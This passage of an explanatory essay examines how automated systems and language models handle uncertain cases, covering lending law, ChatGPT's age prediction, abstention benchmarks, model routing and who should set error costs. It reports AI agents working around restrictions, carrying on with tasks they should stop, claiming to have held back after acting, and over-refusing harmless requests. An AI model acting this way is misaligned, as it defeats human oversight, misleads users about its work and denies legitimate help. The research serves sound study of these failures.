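Withholding these predictions means that some applicants get a decision from an officer who has seen the model's advice, and others get one from an officer who hasn't. Decisions made without the advice may be slower, and they depend more on which officer an applicant gets. If the model's predictions are less certain for members of one ethnic group, more of them will get decisions made without the advice.

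Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination (treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex), since entropy depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 is more plausible. It covers a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

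Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but to justify withholding predictions, a lender would have to show that officers working alone make fewer mistakes on the uncertain cases and explain why a less discriminatory measure would not be enough. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or using the warning flag. The case against the lender is stronger if the uncertainty comes from a calibration error that it could have corrected.

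Sargeant and colleagues consider the warning legally preferable because every applicant goes through the same process and the officer keeps potentially useful information. It is unknown whether the warning leads to better decisions. An officer may ignore it and follow the model anyway, or may count it against the applicant. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases in which the model tentatively recommends a loan and the officer refuses it. They cite research in which most human decisions to overrule a model either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off.

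Warnings may not change much. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing but required five written warnings with each report. Sargeant and colleagues think the warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because judges have limited means of evaluating the tool and tend to stay close to a number they have already seen.

Public bodies in the UK also have a duty to investigate whether their systems are biased. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that it was. Private lenders have no equivalent duty, so an applicant may have to discover the disadvantage before challenging it.

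Data protection law can encourage token human review. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK organisations may make most fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards, including a chance to contest the result. These safeguards do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. An organisation may therefore be tempted to add a reviewer who approves nearly everything, which would deprive people of the formal safeguards without giving them a real review.

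Sargeant and colleagues base their argument on two hypothetical systems, and a court could weigh the disadvantage differently. Also, the warning is an option only when a person makes every decision.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

Before launching ChatGPT's fallback for users whose age is in doubt, OpenAI announced that it would give them the under-18 version. It defended this choice by saying that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. It also admitted that asking adults for identification would be a "privacy compromise".

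OpenAI began introducing age prediction widely in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as their stated age, how long their account has existed and the times of day they use it. If the model predicts that the user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI also defaults to "a safer experience" when it has too little information or is not confident about the user's age. Adults can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

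In August, OpenAI turned the restricted service into a separate version. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that it must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. People get this version automatically if they say they are 13 to 17 or if the model predicts that they are under 18.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes early complaints from adult subscribers who found themselves in the teen version, some of whom objected to sending a selfie to get out of it. These are individual complaints, and neither TechRadar nor OpenAI's announcement gives the share of adults affected. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate how many adults OpenAI is willing to restrict for each minor it protects.

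In March 2026, according to Sherwood News, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had made the opposite error, classifying minors as adults, about 12% of the time. The default for doubtful cases does not protect these minors if the system is confident that they are adults. OpenAI may have improved the model since then. The teen version does not guarantee protection either. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained harmful answers from accounts set up for teenagers.

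As of late November 2026, a new prediction could move an account into the teen version even if its owner had given an adult's date of birth and had already used the adult version. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the owner then receives an email and can verify their age with a selfie or a government ID. Persona handles the verification and, in Italy, may ask for both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops running age predictions on an account once its owner verifies their age.

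For most adults, a mistake means losing part of a service until they complete one check. That burden seems reasonable if the restrictions prevent serious harm to children, although OpenAI's announcement includes no measure of how much harm they prevent. The burden is greater for adults who have no suitable ID, have good reason to avoid sharing their face, or want to discuss a sensitive subject without identifying themselves. According to the help page, verification is not available to every account, but adults can always use it if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version.

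The default may also place a greater burden on people who have shared little about themselves. A new or rarely used account gives the model less data, so its owner is more likely to count as a doubtful case. To get full access, a person who was careful with their data has to provide something more sensitive. If they choose the selfie, Persona has to estimate their age from their face, which is also uncertain.

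### When the uncertainty is real

A developer can reply that unequal abstention is fair as long as the system really is less certain about some people. Forcing it to answer them more often would only produce more mistakes about them. Suppose two groups of 100 people contain easy cases, with a 2% chance of error, and hard ones, with a 30% chance. The first group has 80 easy cases and the second has 50:

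| Policy | First group: answered | First group: error rate | Second group: answered | Second group: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, easy cases only | 80 | 2% | 50 | 2% |
| Equal coverage by answering more of the second group | 80 | 2% | 80 | 12.5% |
| Equal coverage by answering fewer of the first group | 50 | 2% | 50 | 2% |

Raising the second group's coverage to 80 gives its members far less reliable answers. Lowering the first group's coverage to 50 sends 30 people to a reviewer unnecessarily and may lengthen the queue for everyone. The developer is therefore right to object to equal coverage as a goal in itself.

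But the reply assumes that the system's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If a group's scores are too low because of poor calibration, its members wait needlessly, and recalibration would help them without harming anyone else. If the estimates change with an arbitrary setting, as Rosenblatt and Witter found for some methods, the developer cannot cite a person's score as proof that their case is hard. An operator could even deliberately make a system uncertain about a group.

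Even accurate estimates would not justify a single threshold if waiting harms some people much more than others. Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 − *d*, where *d* is the loss from abstaining. If a reviewer replies within minutes, *d* might be 0.1, so the threshold should be 0.9. If the review means a day's travel and lost wages, as it could for patients in the Thai eye clinics, *d* might be 0.4, so the threshold should be 0.6. Applying 0.9 to both people treats their uncertainty equally but ignores how much more the second person loses by waiting.

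An operator could lower the threshold for people who face a long wait, or make the wait shorter. Either would usually be safer than setting thresholds by race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues list group thresholds among the less discriminatory alternatives, but a threshold that openly depended on race could lead to a claim of direct discrimination, which UK law almost never allows an organisation to justify.

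Real uncertainty can also result from earlier decisions about data. A lender with only three past customers from some group can lend to more of them and learn from the results, or pay for better records. If it does neither, it saves money but remains uncertain about the next applicant from that group, who has to wait as a result.

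## What language models and agents do with requests they cannot place

A lender's classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as "lend" and "don't lend", so a programmer can set a fallback action for any input that fits none of them. Developers can't do this with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because it has no fixed list and can write almost any text in reply.

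The model still has to do something with a request that has no good answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model could ask for the weight, explain how to calculate the dose, or refuse to give medical advice. It could also assume the dog weighs 20 kilograms and reply "100 milligrams", which is ten times the right dose for a 2-kilogram chihuahua.

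How a model responds to a request it cannot place depends largely on which replies earned rewards in training. Companies also write guidance for their models, and a business that builds on a model can add its own instructions. Some companies use a separate classifier that can divert a request before the model answers.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 marks from guessing and none from leaving a blank, so guessing always has the higher expected score. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

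Of ten popular tests of language models, nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing invented facts.

Their remedy is to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) marks for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence level stated in the question. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

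*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 mark when *t* is 0.5, 3 marks when it is 0.75 and 9 when it is 0.9. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 1 − *t*.

Suppose two models know exactly the same things. On a test of 100 questions, each has a 95% chance of being right on 60 and a 30% chance on the other 40. One model answers everything, and the other leaves the 40 hard questions blank:

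| Marks deducted per wrong answer | Answers everything | Leaves 40 blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 57 |
| 1 | 38 | 54 |
| 3 | −24 | 48 |
| 9 | −210 | 30 |

With no deduction for wrong answers, the model that guesses leads by 12 marks, and a company that picks the highest-scoring version will release it.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the points deducted for a wrong answer should ideally reflect the harm it does, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. They suggest instead that the instructions state *t*, the level of confidence above which a model should answer, and say that even a random value would do. If a model can follow any stated *t*, whoever writes the instructions can choose the value, whereas ordinary marking sets *t* to zero for everyone.

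The argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how much guessing the incentive causes. Some errors start earlier, when the model learns from a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at that stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

### Questions that have no good answer

AbstentionBench measures how often models hold back when they should. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The questions fall into six kinds, shown here with invented examples:

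| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What was the first tame dog called? |
| False premise | Which airline first flew Labradors to the Moon? |
| Out of date | Which breed won yesterday's dog show? |
| Matter of opinion | Which breed makes the best pet? |
| Missing facts | How much prednisone does my dog need at 5 mg per kilogram? |
| Unclear intention | Can he come too? |

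Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in exam problems. A reply counted as abstention if it expressed ignorance or uncertainty, or pointed out what was wrong with the question. A language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

One study tested whether 20 models would abstain from questions they could not properly answer. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases with incomplete details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, did worse. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Giving them more room to reason improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally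 made them abstain less.

Newer models have the same weakness. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing facts, though they answered most of the complete questions correctly.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Gu and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. In one of their problems, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The question is how many slices are left, but the problem doesn't include the number of slices in the whole pizza. A model might write that the total is missing, assume there were 12 slices, and answer "three".

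When two reasoning models noticed that a question lacked necessary information, they still answered it about three times in five. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B pointed out the missing information in 45.3% of such questions but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same mismatch between what reasoning models register internally and what they tell the user.

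Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models typically needed only the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing from a question. They also gave a few of the questions to 83 people, who spotted unanswerable ones more reliably than the reasoning models did. The people had an easier task, because they chose between two buttons marked "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a reply.

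Training can make models abstain more often when they recognise that a question is unanswerable. Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model list the facts it has, check whether they are sufficient, and declare the question answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it. If the model declares the question unanswerable, it must stop.

| | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
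|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions on which it abstained | 18.6% | 88.5% | 21.1% | 72.4% |
| Answerable questions that it answered | 100% | 92.4% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Answerable questions that it got right | 91.8% | 86.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The rewards behind these results reflect a judgement that abstaining unnecessarily is worse than giving an unsupported answer. On an unanswerable question, the model received 1 for abstaining and 0 for answering. On an answerable one, it received 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. An unnecessary abstention scored 2 points below the best reply, while an unsupported answer scored only 1 point below. For a model that gets 90% of answerable questions right, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance that the question is unanswerable is above about 66%.

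That ratio is strange for a paper that cites medicine as a main motivation and argues that an unsupported medical answer can do more harm than a refusal. The method still made the model abstain much more often, but a hospital might want to reverse the ratio, and would have to retrain the model to do so.

Tsvilodub and colleagues penalised models for any reasoning after they first mentioned that information was missing. The share of unanswerable questions on which four small models abstained then rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, while their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simpler penalty for long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 points.

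### Paying a model to fall back

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a fallback its own reward, *c*, between the 0 for an error and the 1 for a success. A model that maximises its average reward should attempt a task only when its chance of success is above *c*, so *c* is a threshold like Kalai and colleagues' *t*.

Ordinary training often failed to produce this behaviour. In one experiment, a program had to find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. The program almost stopped retreating when doing so earned a reward of 0.1, and always retreated when it earned 0.3 or more. The training method works by comparing good attempts with bad ones, so it has almost nothing to compare once nearly every attempt is a retreat.

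Arora and colleagues solved this by maximising

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(chance of avoiding an error).

The logarithm of a probability falls more and more steeply as the probability approaches zero, so a program that now almost never succeeds still has a strong incentive to try.

They then trained a small language model on maths problems and tested it on AIME, a difficult American competition. At its most cautious setting, with *c* at 0.8, it gave wrong answers to 8.9% of the problems, compared with 79.1% when it was told always to try. The share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong, so it was still overconfident. A model that answered only when it had more than an 80% chance of being right would be wrong less than a fifth of the time.

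A sentence at the end of the prompt selects the setting, so an operator could change it without retraining the model. The most cautious version reads "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

A more cautious model can succeed more often. Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which uncovering a mine ends the game. With no reward for stopping safely, it won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%, often by gambling near the end. With a reward for stopping safely (*c* = 0.5), it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%.

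### When models answer too little

Refusing is the opposite default to guessing, and it denies answers to people with legitimate questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight recent models for both errors: guessing when no option was right, and abstaining when one was. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, each with the option "I abstain from answering". Each model saw every question in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place.

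The first three columns of figures in this table cover the version with the right answer. The shares of right and wrong answers are approximate and follow from the study's published rates:

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Abstained when no option was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63% | 3% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36% | 19% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6% | 38% | 10% |
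| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 0% | 48% | 2% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. Most of the variation came from each model's general tendency to answer.

Wilcox and colleagues class Astra's abstentions, 63% of its responses, as false because a right answer was available. But abstaining is reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, even when one of the options is right, and Astra was rarely wrong when it did answer. Terra beats Astra by 52 to 34 on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses half a mark, Astra leads by about 33 to 28. Someone using Astra to look up Arctic findings would still miss many answers that another model could have given. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no experts reviewed them, so some of the "right" answers may be wrong.

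Models also refuse requests that look dangerous. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentAbstain* that safety training can make them refuse harmless requests too. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner may ask very similar questions, and the model has only the text to tell them apart.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic chose a fallback that lies between answering and refusing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers) to a less capable model. Anthropic named Claude Opus 4.8 as the substitute. It said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average.

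A student with a harmless biology question then gets an answer from Opus instead of a refusal. False alarms therefore do less harm, which justifies a lower threshold and more of them. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of diverted sessions that were harmless, but it could be very high. Suppose that out of 1,000 sessions, one is dangerous and the safeguards divert 40, including that one. For each dangerous user, 39 harmless users get a weaker model. That is much easier to defend than 39 refusals, although it still matters to someone who is paying for the stronger model.

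Users complained about false alarms from the start. Silicon Canals quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic said that it was working to reduce false alarms in biology and that approved biologists could apply to use Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions.

According to Anthropic's description of the switch, quoted by Constellation Research, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model replied. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back, so one false alarm can also affect later questions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5 can refuse the requests its classifiers flag instead of handing them over.

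Anthropic treated people developing advanced language models differently. When Fable 5 detected such work, it limited its help without notifying the user or handing the request to Opus. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this policy by the day after the launch, following a backlash from researchers and developers. People who can see that the model has switched know to look elsewhere if the answer seems poor, but if the limit is hidden, they may blame their own idea or build on a bad answer.

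The rules have since changed in other ways. According to Anthropic's help page, which now covers Fable 5.2, the switch to an Opus model is visible, and people doing even routine cybersecurity work should expect frequent switches. Some requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, now get no substitute answer.

### Agents that carry on

An agent is a language model that can use tools, so it can act on a bad guess, for example by sending an email or booking a flight, before anyone reads its reply. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models as agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one task was safe to carry out and the other differed in a single detail that should have made the agent refuse or ask. The detail might be a missing date, two conflicting records or a broken tool.

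An agent passed a pair only if it got both versions right, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero:

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have almost the same overall score but make different errors. A company mainly worried about unwanted payments might prefer Opus, while one mainly worried about unfinished work might prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and their successors may do better.

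Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the warning sign. Agents were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as deleting a file, than with tasks that only produced a report: they correctly held back 58.5% of the time on tasks that would change something and 61.8% on reports. An agent that considered how much harm its errors could do would need much less doubt to stop before deleting a file than before producing a report.

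Liu and colleagues sorted the agents' behaviour on the tasks they should have declined:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and explained or asked | 59.9% |
| Took no harmful action but did not tell the user there was a problem | 17.8% |
| Carried on as normal | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last kind is rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to check. It also matters whether a model reports a problem before or after it acts. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before reporting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. If they had reported the contradiction first, the user would still have had a seat.

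Anthropic has found similar persistence outside benchmarks. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, it reported that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, although in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still carried on. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything.

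In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers unintended actions Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This fail-closed response also blocks harmless tests, but it doesn't depend on Claude recognising when to stop.

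### Written rules for blocked tasks

Three companies have published guidance that bears on these cases. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. The Model Spec tells models to serve what people value and to treat instructions as normally the best evidence of that. OpenAI dropped many detailed rules on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. The models must use that judgement under human oversight and within firm limits that OpenAI sets.

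Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should behave and why, also relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. If an instruction doesn't cover a case, Claude should consider what the person who wrote it would most plausibly want. The guidance on blocked tasks is more definite. It is much better for Claude to report that it can't find a way to do the task than to get around a safeguard.

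Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, is the strictest of the three about blocked tasks. It ranks human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail the task rather than work around the rules. This means leaving work unfinished even when the restriction is a mistake and going around it would harm nobody. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models would follow it.

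Anthropic's October findings give reason to doubt that, since Claude worked around restrictions even though its constitution advises against doing so. A rule that requires a model to fail a task must also require it to report the failure. The agents that stopped silently in Liu and colleagues' tests did no damage, but a user who heard nothing could reasonably assume the job was done.

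## Who sets the default

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote those rules for their own models. The rules could instead come from the organisations that deploy a system, its users, the people its errors affect, or a regulator or legislature. Each knows something that the others don't, but few bear the full consequences of a mistake.

### Three decisions

Setting a default involves at least three decisions. For the airline's booking form, someone has to estimate the probability that a dog is snub-nosed, someone has to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and someone has to choose the fallback action for dogs the form can't classify.

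A developer could set the probability, because checking it against outcomes takes data and technical skill. Someone who speaks for dogs and their owners could set the cost ratio, which is a judgement about harm that outcomes cannot prove wrong. An airport manager could choose the fallback action, because it depends on practical facts such as whether a clerk works at night.

Bakalar and colleagues describe a similar division at Facebook. Product and policy decisions determine how to weigh people's interests against each other, and a separate analysis measures whether the software achieves that balance. Engineers can then fix a model that fails to achieve it, while complaints about the balance itself go to the people who chose it.

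The decisions depend on each other, because the harm an error does depends on the action that follows. *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence* (Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, 2016) describes forecasts for magistrates who decide whether to release people arrested for domestic violence. Many stakeholders thought it far worse to release someone who then attacked a victim than to detain a harmless person, so the model was built to require strong evidence before forecasting that someone was safe. But officials had not decided what to do with the people it forecast as dangerous, and were considering diversion programmes as well as jail. A needless programme harms a person much less than needless weeks in jail, so nobody could yet say how bad a false positive would be.

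### Developers

Developers often know best how a system fails, and one careful choice can protect thousands of customers who would never look for the setting. But developers rarely know every use of their product, and they have interests of their own. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, Eaglin (2017) objects that developers of tools for predicting reoffending make judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment without any law to guide them, even though their interests differ from the public's.

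Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, made one such judgement. It responded to ProPublica's criticism that it had designed the score to be about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, and that this was the better standard. Popp notes in a 2017 *Penn Gazette* profile of the statistician Richard Berk that Northpointe also kept its code secret. A court that used COMPAS therefore adopted the company's view of fairness without being able to check how the software applied it. Eaglin proposes holding developers accountable at several stages, so that a tool reflects the values of the place that uses it.

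### Philadelphia's probation department

An organisation that deploys a system knows its own staff, budget and legal duties. In 2005, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of its roughly 50,000 clients would commit murder. Officers typically supervised 150 to 200 people each, and the department wanted to concentrate on the most dangerous.

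Before building the model in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) asked officials how bad different errors would be. The officials thought it would be very bad to miss a future murderer. Wrongly flagging someone troubled them less, since it would mainly mean the cost of extra services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they roughly agreed that missing a murderer was ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

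The ratio had a large effect because murder was rare. Only about 1.1% of people in the training data faced charges of murder or attempted murder within two years, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right 99% of the time. Popp reports that in a test on about 30,000 other cases, Berk's model flagged 1,764 people, of whom 137 faced such charges, or about 12 wrong flags for each correct one.

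For daily use, the department wanted to forecast other serious crimes, including robbery, aggravated assault and sexual offences. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, report that a ratio of 10 put far more people in the "High Risk" group than the department could supervise, which was about 15% of cases. After several attempts, the department settled on a ratio of about 2.6.

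Barnes and Hyatt present 2.6 as the relative cost of the two errors, but they calculated it by dividing 11,700 false positives by 4,468 false negatives. This ratio of error counts also depends on how common serious crime is and how well the model detects it, so, as in the chemotherapy example, it need not match the cost ratio. The department's leaders may still have believed that missing a serious offender was ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, but they now knew how many people they would have to supervise.

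The model's ratio of false positives to false negatives may also have been different on new cases. It identified 61% of the serious offenders in the data used to build it, but only 35% in a separate group from 2001. If serious offending was equally common in both groups, the model made fewer than two false positives for each false negative in the second group, instead of 2.6.

Staffing affected who counted as a serious offender. Adding burglary and simple assault to the definition, or looking five years ahead instead of two, would have made the group too large for the department to manage with a ratio it found acceptable.

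In the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013), Barnes argues that an agency's leaders must choose the balance because they have "to live with the consequences of any error". Leaders answer for errors, but probationers and crime victims suffer most of the harm. Officials were least troubled by the error of wrongly classing someone as High Risk. But that person gets closer supervision under stricter rules, and Berk and colleagues mention that breaking a rule, for instance by missing an appointment, can lead to prison.

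The software also had a default for missing information, which reflected computer access more than the leaders' views on harm. It used only Philadelphia records that it could retrieve immediately. If someone had no juvenile record there, it entered their age at first juvenile charge as 100. A person whose only juvenile charges were in another city therefore got the same value as someone who had never had any. Barnes and Hyatt found that adding records from elsewhere did not noticeably improve overall accuracy, but they warn that the model could class a person who was dangerous outside the city as low risk.

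### The people whom errors affect

The people who suffer from an error often understand the harm it does better than an official does. Nurses in Thailand's eye clinics, for example, knew that a hospital referral could cost a patient a day's wages.

Okidegbe (2022), in *The Democratizing Potential Of Algorithms?*, argues that US jurisdictions often buy, build and oversee pretrial risk tools without input from the racially marginalised communities those tools affect most. A similar objection applies to Philadelphia's probation model, though Okidegbe is not writing about it. The department's officials supplied the ratios, and the published accounts of that choice don't mention consulting anyone on probation. Russell likewise wants people from affected communities to discuss such trade-offs with an agency's leaders and staff.

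In a review on the legal site Jotwell, Eaglin writes that jurisdictions from New York City to Sacramento have passed or considered laws requiring public oversight when officials adopt risk tools. Okidegbe, whose article Eaglin was reviewing, argues that such efforts could make the exclusion worse and wants to shift power over the tools to the communities themselves. A public meeting held after officials have chosen a tool may do little more than make their choice look legitimate.

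The people affected would disagree with each other even if they had real power. Berk asks whether it is fair to ignore a parolee's address if doing so exposes law-abiding neighbours to more danger. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) describe the usual result of such arguments as a "contentious stalemate".

People also need information before they can take part. When San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo about the blackout, the company would not disclose how many remote operators it had for each car, according to SFCTA. With unrecognised inputs, it may also be impossible to know in advance who will be affected. Uber could have consulted its passengers about braking, but that would have left out the woman who died in Tempe, who was not a passenger.

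### Asking the public for a ratio

A survey can reach people who would never attend a meeting. Respondents can state a cost ratio directly, give the probability at which a system should act, or choose between two sets of errors. If they answered consistently, all three methods would give the same ratio.

A customer's answers about where to set the default may conflict. Suppose a customer tells the airline that one snub-nosed dog in the hold is as bad as ten refused bookings, but also says the form should block a dog only if it is more likely than not to be snub-nosed. The first answer implies a threshold of about 9%, and the second implies 50%. The airline can't tell which answer better reflects the customer's values.

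Wording can also change people's choices. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the first option as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same option as leading to 400 deaths, only 22% chose it. People might also judge Philadelphia's model differently depending on whether they heard that it caught 61% of serious offenders or that it missed 39%.

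In an experiment on criminal risk assessment, 575 Americans chose cost ratios for different offences and stages of the justice process. They generally accepted more false positives than false negatives, but not as many as existing tools allow. Their answers varied with the seriousness of the offence, which is reasonable, but also with how good they were with numbers.

Someone then has to decide how to combine the answers. If half the public chooses a ratio of 1 and half chooses 99, the average ratio is 50, which gives a threshold of about 2%. Averaging the corresponding thresholds, 50% and 1%, instead gives 25.5%, which implies a ratio of about 3. Both methods treat every person equally, but averaging the ratios would make the system act on far weaker evidence.

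The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions on whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. Its participants were volunteers and did not represent the world's population. The scenarios also specified who each person was, whereas Uber's software could not identify what it had detected. Answers about whether to save a doctor or a jogger therefore don't determine how hard a car should brake for an object that has a 20% chance of being a person.

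Surveys are more useful for ruling out a default than for finding the exact ratio. If almost everyone, however the question is worded, wants the form to block a dog at a probability between 5% and 30%, the airline will struggle to defend a threshold of 50%. Philadelphia's experience also suggests showing people the likely number of errors before they give a final answer, since the department changed its first ratio once its leaders saw the results. If a survey includes staffing limits, the answers will partly reflect the budget, so people should answer both with and without those limits.

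### When users can choose for themselves

Users have the best claim to choose the default when both kinds of error fall mainly on them. Someone who would rather read ten advertisements than lose one letter can set their own spam filter to let more mail through. Hospitals apply a similar principle to resuscitation. If staff don't know a patient's wishes, they normally try to restart the heart, but patients can refuse this in advance.

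Users have a weaker claim to set the default when their choice puts other people at risk. Tesla once let drivers choose how assertively its driver-assistance software behaved, and under some settings the car could roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The driver saved a few seconds, but anyone the car failed to detect bore much of the risk. In 2022, after discussions with the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature.

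Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found in a 2016 study that participants generally approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people outside, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers. If each buyer chose the setting, pedestrians would probably get less protection than the buyers thought right.

Some settings affect both the user and others. On the booking form, an owner could reasonably choose between sending another photograph and waiting for the clerk, although choosing the clerk makes other customers wait longer. The owner should not be able to lower the standard for putting a pug in the hold, because the dog would bear the risk and cannot agree to it. Similarly, OpenAI doesn't let ChatGPT users turn off its age check just by saying they are adults, since children could say the same.

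The default matters even when users can change it, because many people never open the settings. The designer therefore has to choose a default that is reasonable for someone who does not know it exists.

### Doubt about who is a civilian

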